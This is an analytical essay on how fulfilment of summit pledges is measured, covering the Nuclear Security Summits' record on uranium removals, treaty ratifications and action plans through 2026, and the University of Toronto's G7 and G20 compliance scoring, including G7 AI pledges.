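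The 2012 Seoul communiqué contained two goals with dates. In it, leaders urged countries to announce by the end of 2013 how they would minimise their use of highly enriched uranium. Cann and colleagues found in July 2013 that 18 of the 22 participants with at least a kilogram of the material had announced plans or taken action. That is 82 percent, the same as the rate for house gifts in Cann's paper. However, a country could meet this goal just by publishing a plan. The leaders also wanted the amendment on protecting nuclear material to be in force by 2014, but it did not take effect until May 2016.

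### Progress reports without a common form

The analysts depended on what governments chose to disclose. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a standard reporting table, which officials had discussed at a sherpa meeting in Buenos Aires in November 2010. Cann describes "stiff resistance" from some participants, and the meeting produced only a general agreement to report, with no rules about content. In the 2016 study, Cann and colleagues link the resistance to a traditional belief that good nuclear security requires secrecy.

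Nearly every government reported anyway. The 2013 study counts 50 reports from the 53 countries at Seoul. The 2018 study, by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, counts 49 for Seoul, 49 for The Hague in 2014 and 51 for the last summit. Many later reports were longer and clearer than the first. Before the summits, governments had said very little publicly about nuclear security, often no more than a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA's annual conference.

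Cann warned in 2012 that free-form reports would let countries describe what they did well and leave out the rest. If a pledge is missing from a report, the government may have dropped it, may be keeping the work secret, or may be waiting to announce its progress. Cann and colleagues thought in 2013 that some countries were holding back achievements for an IAEA conference that month or for the next summit. For the studies of 2016 and 2018, the analysts sent each country's draft profile to its embassy in Washington, which could correct details and suggest additions. The embassies were well placed to point out achievements that the analysts had missed, but they had little reason to volunteer failures.

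Cann cites the Global Partnership as an example of what happens when nobody agrees on a reporting format at the start. In 2002 the G8, as the G7 was called while Russia belonged to it, promised the programme $20 billion over ten years. Its members published few accounts of their spending, and none was complete. When the G8 later asked a group of experts to assess the programme, their published assessment covered only representative cases. Researchers at King's College London who tried to evaluate the programme independently had to rely largely on interviews with people involved.

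Davenport reports that a third of the participants at the last nuclear summit, 17 countries led by the Netherlands, agreed to support a single reporting form. This was more than five years after the meeting in Buenos Aires. The governments also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, whose mandate includes assessing whether countries carry out their summit commitments (govinfo, 2016). Two years later, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

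### From pledges to lists of actions

Cann and colleagues changed their method in the 2013 study, once they had progress reports from nearly every country. Earlier editions had followed only the pledges on the White House list, but the new one covered anything a country had done for nuclear security. Since the Seoul summit, 24 countries had improved the security of materials or facilities, 42 had strengthened their laws and institutions, and 22 had acted against smuggling. Another category, "culture", covered 49 countries and included training courses, workshops and academic programmes, so a country could qualify by hosting a workshop it had never promised to hold. These figures measure activity and cannot be turned into a fulfilment rate, because they are not based on a list of promises.

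The same is largely true of the 2018 total of more than 935 "distinct commitments". Kutchesfahani and colleagues found between 8 and 30 per country, with an average of 18. According to their methodology page, most of the information comes from the progress reports, and the country profiles illustrate how the summits led to "tangible actions". The profiles mix finished and continuing work, which readers have to tell apart by verb tense. They leave out work a country finished before the summits began.

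The profiles confirm that this is mainly a count of reported actions. The first four, for Algeria, Argentina, Armenia and Australia, contain 58 entries apart from joint statements. Of these, 56 describe things the countries had done, and the other two are promises by Algeria and Australia to use only low-enriched uranium. One of Argentina's entries is the Buenos Aires sherpa meeting, listed under education and training.

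The 2018 study also gives a much lower count of national commitments: more than 70 for the first summit and more than 100 for each of the others, or at least 370 altogether. That is closer to the White House's total of about 350, which includes the nearly 90 pledges it counted in 2016. Holgate's essay in the same volume calls all 935 "house gifts", which overstates how many promises the summits produced. The study gives no fulfilment rate, and readers could not calculate one from the profiles because governments rarely report what they have failed to do.

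### What happened to the gift baskets

Neither the 2015 review by Cann and colleagues nor the 2018 study gives a fulfilment rate for gift baskets. Cann and colleagues reviewed 15 baskets, 14 from the 2014 summit and one a 2012 agreement on medical isotopes. They described what the signatories had done but did not code each country's performance. The 2018 study records who signed each basket but does not assess how far they carried it out.

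The main finding is that groups did better when their statement named a clear product or result than when its commitments were vague and had no timetable. For example, France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed a working group on transport security in 2012. They held a tabletop emergency exercise in 2013 and were preparing another, on air and rail transport, for 2015. By contrast, the countries that had signed a statement on protecting sensitive information were continuing to "review and update" their rules, a task with no obvious end.

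This comparison has a weakness, because results are easier to trace to clear promises than to vague ones. If a vague statement led a ministry to improve its procedures, an outside analyst might never connect the two. Failures to keep clear promises are also easier to see. The isotope agreement aimed to end the use of highly enriched uranium in European production by 2015, but by March of that year the work was expected to last until at least 2017. A group developing new reactor fuel had also run into technical problems. Precise wording may have helped officials track these projects, but it did not make the engineering easier, and the reactor conversions among the house gifts were also slow.

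Some of the progress may also have come before the pledge. One group of countries had promised to secure their most dangerous radioactive sources by 2016. All of them had registered support for the IAEA's code of conduct on such sources, but Cann and colleagues note that some may have done so before the 2014 summit.

The most ambitious basket committed 35 countries to apply the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines in their national rules. The IAEA circulated it to all its members in October 2014 so that others could join, but none had by the following March. Jordan joined in November 2015, and China and India followed at the last summit, bringing the total to 38 by the White House's count. That total counts promises to change national rules and does not show how many countries have changed them.

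### How the coding rules affect the result

Only the 2012 list has enough detail for a recount. The table applies different rules to Cann's 68 pledges, using the evidence available in early 2012.

| Rule | Completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cann's own codes | 56 of 68 | 82% |
| Leave out the eight measures finished before the summit | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Accept a bill or an enabling law as "moving toward" or "accelerating" ratification (Australia, and the United States twice) | 59 of 68 | 87% |
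| Require the underlying project to be finished (fails the Chinese and Indian centres, the Seoul summit, an IAEA review in the United States and Russia's plutonium disposal) | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Count only treaties, materials and reactors, without the two finished before the summit | 10 of 21 | 48% |

Leaving out work that countries had already finished lowers the rate by only two percentage points, because they completed most of their other pledges too. The rate depends far more on which pledges are counted. On this evidence, a government that promised a conference or a contribution in 2010 almost always delivered within two years, while one that promised a ratification, a removal or a reactor conversion had about an even chance of finishing in that time.

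None of these rules separates what the summit caused from what governments had planned anyway, and the summit's likely influence varies even among the eight early measures. Finland hosted its security review two months after Obama first proposed a summit, and had probably arranged it before then. Malaysia passed its law on sensitive exports in April 2010, within two weeks of the summit's opening, so the prospect of the meeting may well have led its parliament to act sooner. The 2012 count lists both only as "completed".

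## What changed in nuclear security during and after the summits

While the summits were running, thirteen countries and Taiwan got rid of all their highly enriched uranium (HEU). *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) reports that this moved more than three tonnes of material to secure storage in the United States or Russia. It also counts 32 buildings with better protection for weapons-usable material and 328 border crossings with new radiation detectors. Until 2009, William Tobey was a deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency in charge of such removals.

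The three tonnes removed were about 1 percent of the world's civilian stock and less than 0.2 percent of the total, which Tobey puts at 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium. Weight understates the benefit, because a bomb needs only kilograms and thieves can't steal material from a country that has none. Still, much larger changes happened without the summits. By the end of 2008, Russia had diluted nearly 400 tonnes of its own HEU, which the United States bought as reactor fuel.

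### How many countries still hold the material

Cann and colleagues (2016) report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24 between 2010 and the end of 2015. Holgate (2018) reports a fall from more than 50 to 22. Both can be right, because Holgate's starting figure comes from a much earlier date. During the Cold War, research reactors that ran on HEU went to American and Soviet client states, and at one point more than 50 countries had weapons-usable material. At least 18 of them must have given it up before the first summit. Measured from the 2010 figure of 32, the drop by 2018 is ten countries, though the summary of the 2018 volume reads as if the summit pledges had produced the whole fall from more than 50.

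It is less clear why Tobey counts thirteen countries that cleared out their HEU when the total fell by only eight. Part of the reason may be the baseline. The first edition of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) Nuclear Security Index ranked 32 countries (Security Magazine, *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security*, January 2012). If the figure of 32 comes from that index, it leaves out countries that had already cleared out their HEU, such as Chile. The analysts may also have used different minimum quantities. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, gives a third number, fifteen countries without civilian stocks.

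Progress has almost stopped since the last summit. Of the 23 countries without nuclear weapons that held weapons-usable material at the start, eight had eliminated it by the end of 2015. Neakrase finds that only two of the other 15 have done so since 2016. NTI still counts 22 countries with such material, including nine that have nuclear weapons and will presumably keep it.

The slowdown was sharp, but the easy cases were already complete. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, judges that the remaining civilian holders are unwilling or unable to act, for political or technical reasons. But she notes that every new research reactor now runs on low-enriched uranium, though no treaty requires it.

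The number of countries with material also stays the same when one of them makes more. In mid-2025, Iran had about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that outsiders could no longer locate with confidence.

### Military stocks and Russia's absence

The removals came almost entirely from civilian sites, while most of the world's material was in military programmes. The leaders' 2010 communiqué recognised a duty to secure all nuclear material, including material in weapons. But many nuclear-armed governments refused to discuss their military programmes explicitly, and the existing rules gave others little leverage. The IAEA has no authority over military stocks, and the amended treaty on physical protection covers only peaceful uses. Resolution 1540 of the UN Security Council does cover military material, but it requires only "appropriate, effective" security and, as Tobey points out,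 does not define those terms.

Secrecy did not guarantee good protection. Tobey recalls that an 82-year-old nun and two other people got through several barriers at Y-12, the main American store of HEU. Holgate argued in 2018 that countries without nuclear weapons had contributed to the impasse because they could not say precisely what assurances they wanted.

Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear material, boycotted the final summit. Its foreign ministry complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered with the work of bodies such as the IAEA. It also called the summits' political agenda "exhausted". Tobey suspects that the sanctions imposed after Russia seized Crimea and Putin's poor relations with Obama mattered as much as these reasons. By the time of the summit, American and Russian experts had almost stopped working together on nuclear security inside Russia.

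Most of the joint US-Russian work on nuclear security in Russia predated the summits. In 2005, Bush and Putin launched an initiative at Bratislava that sped up security improvements at Russian nuclear sites and set a deadline of 2008. By the end of that year, the two countries had completed the work at 148 sites. This is a good precedent for a deadline set by leaders, but it involved only two governments and had a large American budget and a technical programme that was already running.

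### Ratifications of the 2005 amendment

The amendment to the treaty on physical protection was the main legal change of the summit years. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) found in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that 93 states had ratified it by mid-March 2016. It needed 102 ratifications to come into force, two thirds of the parties to the original treaty, and it did so in May. So at least nine governments must have ratified it in the weeks around the final summit.

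| Period | New ratifications | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to early 2009 | 24 | 6 to 7 |
| Early 2009 to mid-March 2016 | 69 | About 10 |
| Mid-March to May 2016 | At least 9 | Under two months in all |
| May 2016 to December 2019 | 20 | 5 to 6 |
| Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 5 | 2 to 3 |

The figures in the first three rows come from Bunn and colleagues. The fourth row comes from Roth and Bunn's *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, a paper for a 2020 IAEA conference, and the last comes from Holgate's 2025 paper.

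Ratification clearly sped up in the summit years, and the rush in spring 2016 fits the pattern of a deadline. Some of those governments may have held their paperwork for the summit. American pressure also played a part. Bunn and colleagues report that Pakistan's nuclear command approved ratification in February 2016 after a diplomatic push by the United States, which had ratified only the year before.

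The slowdown in ratifications after 2016 is less telling than it looks, because fewer states were left to ratify the amendment. Between early 2009 and March 2016, the number of parties to the original treaty that had not ratified it fell from about 120 to 60, and on average about 11 percent of these holdouts ratified each year. Between May 2016 and December 2019, the number fell from about 50 to 37, and roughly 12 or 13 percent of the holdouts ratified each year. By this measure, ratification did not slow in the first years after the summits. The amendment's entry into force may itself have attracted new parties.

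Countries invited to the summits were more likely than others to ratify the amendment. In the 2018 volume that contains Holgate's essay, the retired ambassador Kees Nederlof writes that 116 of the treaty's 156 parties had accepted it, and only six of the 53 summit countries had not. So 47 of the 53 invited countries (89 percent) had ratified, compared with 69 of the roughly 105 others (about two thirds).

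The gap does not measure the summits' effect, because the organisers chose countries with nuclear material, which had more reason to join a treaty about protecting it, and some had ratified before anyone proposed a summit. The states they left out were also unusual. In January 2016, six countries with weapons-usable material had not ratified. Pakistan and South Africa had attended the summits. Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria had not been invited, but they probably had other reasons for not ratifying.

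The uninvited states still joined in large numbers. Only 24 states had ratified by early 2009. Even if all 24 were uninvited, at least 45 other uninvited states ratified between then and mid-2018. Either the amendment was spreading for other reasons or the summits influenced governments that never attended. Neakrase thinks the summits sped up ratification among states that didn't take part, which is possible, since participants lobbied other countries. If so, the uninvited states are a poor guide to what would have happened without the summits.

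Ratification may also change little in practice. The amendment requires national rules on nuclear security but sets no specific standard for them. Parties must tell the IAEA which laws implement the treaty, but Nederlof found that only a small share had done so under the original version.

### Did the summits cause the removals?

American-led removals of nuclear material were well under way before 2010. According to Tobey, nearly two tonnes had gone to secure storage by the end of 2008, and 52 research reactors in 30 countries had switched from HEU to low-enriched fuel. Bush had doubled the budgets for this work after the 11 September 2001 attacks. So the summits did not create the programme, its funding or most of the technical knowledge behind the later removals.

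Reactor conversions slowed during the summit years, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the five years after. Operators closed more reactors in the second period, mainly in Russia, and some of the remaining reactors had no suitable replacement fuel. The summits may still have had some effect on conversions, but they could not overcome the technical difficulties, which also delayed the conversions pledged in 2010.

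The best argument for the summits is that they helped some stalled projects get approved. Tobey writes that, especially before the first summit, many removals, conversions and security improvements needed only final approval, which was held up mainly for bureaucratic reasons. He credits the summits with securing agreement on some of them. His view deserves some weight because he had helped run the programmes under Bush and had no obvious interest in crediting Obama's summits. It is not fully independent, though, because he drew on conversations with Samore and another senior American who attended all four meetings.

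The dates of the removals partly support the idea that countries timed them to the summits. Chile lost its last HEU a month before the first summit, and Ukraine and Mexico lost theirs in the month of the second. But the Czech Republic shipped material out in March 2013, a year before the next summit, and Hungary in November 2013. Moving uranium depends on casks, aircraft, licences and the state of the reactor as well as on politics, so officials could not always have met a summit date even if they wanted to.

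Lower US funding may also have contributed to the slowdown after 2016. Weeks before the last summit, Obama proposed cutting funding for nuclear security cooperation abroad by 24 percent. In 2013 his administration had expected to request almost twice what he proposed for the same budget year. Officials explained that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended. Tobey answers that useful work remained, including at 74 civilian research reactors that still ran on HEU. The slowdown coincided with less money, harder cases and the end of the summits, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

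The summits probably sped up some removals of nuclear material that were already in preparation, by months in some cases and perhaps by years in others. There is much less reason to think that they persuaded governments to give up material they had meant to keep. Earlier removal was still valuable in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2014.

### What security experts thought had driven change

For *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, Bunn and Harrell (2014) asked experts why their countries had tightened security. In 2012 they approached experts in all 26 countries that had nuclear weapons or enough weapons-usable material to need the strictest protection. They received answers from 16, and from Australia and Norway, which had smaller amounts. Most respondents managed security at a nuclear site or worked for a regulator. Bunn and Harrell promised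 respondents anonymity and consulted one per country, except for two in the United States and three in Russia.

Nearly all respondents said that rules had become much stricter over the previous 15 years. They then rated eleven possible causes from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (the dominant cause).

- Incidents abroad came first. All but three respondents rated them 3 or 4, and many mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001.
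- Incidents at home came next, followed by security reviews at nuclear sites and recommendations from the IAEA.
- International legal obligations, technical help from other countries, and pressure from parliaments, the press or the public were of medium importance, with average ratings between 1.6 and 2.
- Decisions that individual policymakers took for their own reasons, recommendations from other states and demands from nuclear suppliers came last.

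The survey's list of causes did not include summits. Only two of the 15 years it covered came after the first summit, and its questions about causes dealt with rules and protection at sites, whereas the most visible summit results were removals of nuclear material. The survey therefore cannot show that the summits failed, but it casts doubt on some of the ways they were supposed to work. The experts ranked advice from other governments and personal decisions by policymakers low, although they probably would not have seen a president overruling a ministry before a summit as a separate cause.

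The middling rating for legal obligations is also relevant to the ratifications. Bunn and Harrell suggest that the existing agreements were too vague to force much change. The high rating for IAEA recommendations, however, suggests that technical guidance has more influence than its voluntary status implies. The IAEA published a stronger version of its main guidelines in 2011.

The exact ranking may not be reliable, because experts from the same country sometimes disagreed about the same events, and Bunn and Harrell think countries with progress to report were more likely to take part. But the main result fits later events in Belgium. The survey's Belgian expert said public unease about armed private guards had held back reform. Belgium attended all four summits, but it moved to station armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the November 2015 Paris attacks.

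### The five action plans

At the last summit, the leaders tried to hand their work to five existing bodies: the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership. They agreed on an action plan for each, and Tobey counts 137 commitments across the five plans. The summit countries made up only part of each body's membership, so they could not give it instructions and instead promised to support the listed steps as members.

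Almost four years later, Roth and Bunn found that the plans had mostly endorsed work already planned or under way, and that only a fraction of the new items had been carried out.

| Body | Progress by early 2020 | Main shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Some activity in all 13 areas of its plan | No increase in money or political standing |
| Global Initiative | Three new members, continued training and exercises | No public evidence of much better security at nuclear sites |
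| Global Partnership | Tens of millions of dollars in planned projects, better project reports | No rapid funding, new members or higher profile with G7 leaders |
| Interpol | Progress in all four areas of its plan | An unfinished online course |
| United Nations | A review meeting in 2017, 12 new parties to the convention on nuclear terrorism | Low attendance at the meeting, no visible rise in donations |

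Interpol has the best record, but its plan was also the one that officials wrote most closely around what the organisation already hoped to do. This is the selection effect again, in a milder form. Still, Interpol's staff said they used the plan as a road map and as proof of high-level support, so it may have helped them protect work they would have wanted to do anyway.

The IAEA mattered most, because the leaders had expected it to take the central role and had promised it "reliable and sufficient resources". Its nuclear security division spent €38 million in each of the financial years 2015–16 and 2016–17, then €28 million and €24 million in the next two, a fall of 37 percent in two years. Spending in a single year can depend on a few large projects, but voluntary contributions, which pay for most of the division's work, did not rise significantly after the summits.

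Other parts of the IAEA plan had mixed results. The agency carried out 15 peer reviews of national security arrangements in about three years, roughly the same pace as before. A few countries, including Canada and Sweden, published some of the findings, but most published nothing. The participants had also promised to build a strong security culture into their national systems, meaning that staff at every level take security seriously. Roth and Bunn found little evidence that any of them had done so, and note that the United States did not require its nuclear operators to have a security culture programme.

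The first big test came in December 2016, when the IAEA held a conference for ministers. American diplomats had worked for months to carry over the summits' practice of bringing deliverables. But ministers read out five-minute statements and made no major new commitments, and their joint declaration was weaker than the one from 2013. Eight months earlier, many of the same governments had brought more than 100 national commitments to the summit in Washington.

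Roth and Bunn attribute part of the difficulty at the IAEA to resentment among members not invited to the summits. But Holgate, then the American ambassador to the agency, says the arguments at the conference over money, military material and disarmament came mostly from countries that had been very active at the summits. If she is right, the same governments behaved quite differently on the same subject when their leaders were not coming. This is some of the better evidence that the leaders' presence mattered, although the comparison is far from clean because governments had just used up their best announcements in April and Obama, who had attracted many of the leaders, was about to leave office.

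During this period, Holgate found that working-level officials in the ministries often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The Nuclear Security Contact Group, which was supposed to keep those officials in touch, made slow progress. Roth and Bunn blame the loss of deadlines and of access to people at the top.

### The record to 2026

By 2025, Holgate described nuclear security as in "a phase of regression". The Contact Group had stopped functioning during the pandemic. The Global Initiative was suspended because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together, and the Global Partnership had turned to chemical and biological threats. The IAEA completed three peer reviews in 2024, down from five or six annually before the pandemic, and its nuclear security fund had fewer donors and less money. The Trump administration was cutting American programmes heavily. One former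 summit host, which Holgate does not name, had said openly that it was no longer focusing on nuclear security.

The joint pledges, known as gift baskets, have also lost momentum. The IAEA had circulated eleven of them to its members so that more countries could join. Holgate found most of them dormant, and only the one on insider threats had gained a new country in five years. Neakrase is slightly more positive and lists three that still produce regular work. Belgium and the United States organise meetings and keep the work going on insider threats, Britain does so on transport security, and Norway on reducing the use of HEU.

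NTI's Nuclear Security Index scores countries on public information about their rules, their treaty commitments and the risks around them. NTI (2020) reported that fewer countries had improved their scores since 2018 than in earlier periods. According to NTI's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), the 2023 edition of the index showed conditions in the countries with weapons-usable material getting worse overall for the first time. NTI found that eleven of these countries had cut back on measures that reassure other countries about their security. Only Belarus and Britain had improved in this area, both by hosting peer reviews.

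Part of the 2023 decline had little to do with summit pledges. The scores include each country's political stability and level of crime, a component that worsened in 12 of the 22 countries with material. According to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*, the median score of countries in the Global South without such material rose by 3.5 points after 2020, the largest rise since the summits ended. Many of these countries had never attended a summit.

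The latest edition, which NTI (2026) published on 15 September 2026 during the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna, continues both trends. Its main finding is that the countries with the greatest responsibility are pulling back while the risks grow, and that a new group is taking the lead. NTI describes this group as proof that progress is still possible. NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) lists officials from Senegal, Jordan and Britain among the speakers at the launch. Of these three countries, only Britain has weapons-usable material.

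Not all of this decline can be blamed on the end of the summits. The pandemic interrupted inspections and meetings, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement at the IAEA much harder. But some of the decline came earlier. The IAEA division's spending had already fallen by 2019, and the Index showed weaker progress between 2018 and 2020. At least part of the decline therefore fits the 2016 warning by Cann and colleagues that pressure on governments would disappear once no further summit was scheduled.

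How well a result has lasted depends largely on its form. The HEU removals have held, since none of these sources reports that a country that gave up its HEU has acquired more. Holgate writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the attempt to continue a "culture of deliverables" at the IAEA has foundered. Groups, funds and joint statements that needed fresh effort every year have mostly faded.

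The IAEA has continued to hold ministerial conferences, with uneven results. More ministers came in 2020 than in 2016, but fewer came in 2024, when governments failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. More than 70 countries instead supported a statement by the conference's co-presidents. At least 25 countries joined each of two new joint statements on nuclear energy and security, so countries still use gift baskets, though most of the original ones have lapsed. The next conference is due in 2028.

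The amended treaty has its own review schedule, but it guaranteed only one conference, five years after it came into force. Any later conference needs a request from a majority of the parties. In 2020, Roth and Bunn reported that the United States and many other supporters of the IAEA action plan were reluctant to back further conferences, although the plan had called for regular ones. The first conference took place in 2022, a few weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the parties still agreed on a final document by consensus. The United States had already submitted a joint proposal for further conferences that March. A majority of the parties supported it, and the next conference is due in 2027.

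## How G7 and G20 pledges are scored, and the results

Cann and colleagues left the nuclear summits' communiqués out of their count because the texts set no measurable goals for individual countries. Most G7 and G20 pledges appear in texts of the same kind, but volunteers at the University of Toronto score them anyway. The university's G7 Research Group has published a compliance report every year since 1996. The G20 Research Group, run by the same people, has applied the method to G20 summits since the first one in 2008.

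Leaders quote compliance scores, though a score of 80 percent does not mean that governments achieved 80 percent of their objectives. At the 2015 G7 summit, the German chancellor Angela Merkel said that independent institutions were checking which objectives the G7 achieved, and that the University of Toronto put compliance at about 80 percent. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025) prints her remarks on its title page.

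### What counts as a commitment

Analysts for both groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They first go through the summit's texts and pick out every commitment. A sentence has to pass five tests:

- It contains a distinct action or goal.
- It is precise enough to measure. "Peace" and "prosperity" are usually too general on their own, but "growth" passes because economists measure it.
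- It binds the members politically. "Commit", "pledge" and "will" qualify, "welcome" and "urge" usually do not, and "support" and "promote" depend on the context.
- It concerns future action.
- It binds the members themselves or an organisation they control. "NATO should" counts in a G7 text, because G7 members dominate NATO, but would not count in a text by the BRICS countries.

One sentence can contain several commitments. If leaders promise to import less energy by saving energy and by developing alternative sources, analysts count two, because they can measure each method separately. But a promise to fight terrorist financing, "including" seven named sources of money, counts as one. Totals vary a little under rules like these. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists 148 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit in Canada. The same two people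 give 150 in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026), an article for the next summit.

A promise to continue existing work also counts. The manual's justification is that such work would normally lapse, or governments would take it less seriously, if leaders did not reaffirm it each year. That may be true of some programmes, but the justification assumes what would have happened without the summit. If leaders mostly reaffirm work that their ministries would have continued anyway, these promises will score well without changing what governments do.

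### Which commitments the analysts score

The groups don't have time to check every commitment, so they select a few, called priority commitments. The number depends partly on how many volunteers are available. The selection must cover the summit's main themes and roughly match the balance of subjects in its texts. Analysts then consider whether they can measure performance and whether members can comply at least partly within a year. Finally, they consider how much a commitment matters to experts and interested groups in the host country.

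Analysts scored 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis, or 14 percent. Rudolph and MacKellar scored 20 of the 469 that G7 leaders made at Apulia in Italy in 2024, or 4 percent. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025) scored 13 of 174, or 7 percent. The analysts choose commitments by judgement, not at random, so there is no way to calculate a margin of error for the ones they leave out.

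The preference for pledges that members can start to fulfil within a year probably raises the scores. At the nuclear summits, pledges to convert reactors and ratify treaties were the slowest to be fulfilled, and this preference might have excluded some of them. For pledges with a later deadline, the analysts divide the task into equal yearly parts. If members promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, they should raise $20 billion in the first year, with each member's share depending on the size of its economy. This method works for money but less well for a law or a building, which may show little progress until the end.

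### From three scores to a percentage

Each member receives one of three scores on each priority commitment. Full compliance earns +1. Partial compliance, or work that is still in progress, earns 0. A member that fails to comply, or does the opposite of what it promised, gets −1. The analysts average these scores and convert the average, S, into a percentage, P:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

At Kananaskis, leaders promised to "support countries facing debt challenges". The eight members scored as follows:

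| Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The scores add up to +1, so the average is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125, and P = 50 × 1.125 = 56 percent. (The written summary has 57 percent, probably because someone rounded the average to 0.13 before converting it. The summaries contain several slips like this, so the figures here come from the tables.)

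Only two of the eight members, or 25 percent, fully complied with the debt pledge. If all eight had only partly complied, the score would still have been 50 percent. Very different behaviour can also produce the same score. The members scored 56 percent on a pledge about transnational repression, which means governments threatening or attacking their critics abroad. Four members fully complied, one partly complied and three failed.

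These percentages are therefore not comparable with the fulfilment rates for the nuclear summits. On the Toronto scale, Cann's 2012 list would score 90 percent instead of 82, because each of the 11 pledges in progress would count as half.

### The results

The table gives the scores for three recent summits and shows how often the analysts awarded each of the three marks.

| Summit | Pledges scored | Compliance score | Full compliance (+1) | Partial (0) | Failure (−1) |
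|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kananaskis, G7, 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| Apulia, G7, 2024 | 20 of 469 | 92% | 84% | 16% | 1% |
| Rio de Janeiro, G20, 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% | 50% | 41% | 9% |

At Rio, then, a score of 70 percent means that members fully complied in half of the cases.

Earlier G7 summits scored 96 percent (Hiroshima, 2023) and 90 percent (2021 and 2022). Much of the drop to 80 percent at Kananaskis seems to come from the choice of pledges. Several subjects appear in both the Apulia and Kananaskis selections, and most of their scores did not fall. Border management stayed at 100 percent and closing digital divides at 94 percent, while infrastructure rose from 94 to 100 percent and action against people smugglers from 69 to 88 percent. The score for forests fell from 100 to 75 percent, though the two pledges had different wording. The lowest scores at Kananaskis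 were mostly for pledges with no close equivalent in the Apulia selection: two on wildfires (both 69 percent), two on transnational repression (56 and 75 percent), the one on debt, and one on a plan for trade in critical minerals (31 percent).

G20 scores are usually lower than G7 scores. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) gives an average of 71 percent over 447 assessments from 2008 to 2024. Averages by subject range from 81 percent for economic policy to 60 percent for crime and corruption, excluding regional security, which the G20 research group has assessed only once. John Kirton directs both that group and its G7 counterpart.

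Scores vary more between members than between subjects. On the Rio pledges, the European Union and Brazil, which hosted the summit, each scored 92 percent, while Argentina and Russia scored 42 percent and the United States 27 percent. The range was narrower at Kananaskis, from 95 percent for the European Union to 65 percent for Japan. Statistical studies have examined whether hosts generally do better and what else predicts a high score.

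Comparisons over long periods are less reliable. The score for the first G20 summit, 83 percent, is based on a single pledge. The Toronto group produced the G20 reports with a research centre in Moscow until 2022, and the two have published separately since then. Wu and Kaur's table of past results also contains errors. For example, it gives the United States an average of −0.38 and a score of 81 percent for the 2021 Rome summit, but −0.38 converts to 31 percent.

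### The United States before and after a change of president

President Joe Biden agreed to the Rio pledges in November 2024. Donald Trump took office two months later and was president for most of the period that Wu and Kaur assessed. They gave the United States +1 on two pledges, 0 on three and −1 on the other eight, including those on biodiversity, health systems and women's employment. The resulting score of 27 percent was the lowest of the 21 members. Trump agreed to the Kananaskis pledges in June 2025, and the United States scored 73 percent on those.

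The Kananaskis pledges differed from the Rio ones and may have been easier to keep, so the scores don't establish that governments keep their own promises and drop their predecessors'. The other seven G7 members averaged 84 percent on the Rio pledges and 81 percent on the Kananaskis ones, so the Kananaskis pledges were not easier for them. They may still have been easier for the Trump administration, which had helped to write them. The Kananaskis texts contained no commitments on clean energy and many on AI, quantum technology and critical minerals.

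The Apulia scores provide a better comparison because the analysts assessed the same 20 pledges before and after the change of US president. Rudolph and MacKellar report that the US score fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent in May 2025. No other member's score fell over that period. The new administration's policies are by far the most likely explanation.

US presidents have not always kept their own summit pledges better than those they inherited. According to Wu and Kaur, the United States scored 93 percent on the pledges from the Riyadh summit of November 2020, which Trump had agreed to and Biden inherited. It scored only 68 percent on the pledges that Trump made at Hamburg in 2017 and had to keep himself. Compliance seems to depend less on who made a pledge than on whether the government in office wants to do what was pledged, which is what a selection effect would produce.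 A high score can therefore disappear within months when a government's plans change.

### The G7's AI pledges

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, December 2025) reported that G7 members' compliance with their AI pledges averaged 92 percent, compared with the G7's long-term average of 78 percent across all subjects. Kirton concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. He wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon Web Services organised with two other bodies alongside a meeting of G7 ministers.

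The average comes from four assessments.

| Summit | Pledge, in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |

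Kirton counts 57 AI pledges by the G7 from 2018 to 2024, so these four are 7 percent of the total. Of the four, only the Hiroshima pledge named a definite result and a date. The Biarritz pledge would be hard for a government to break, because it was only to "continue to explore ways to advance our work".

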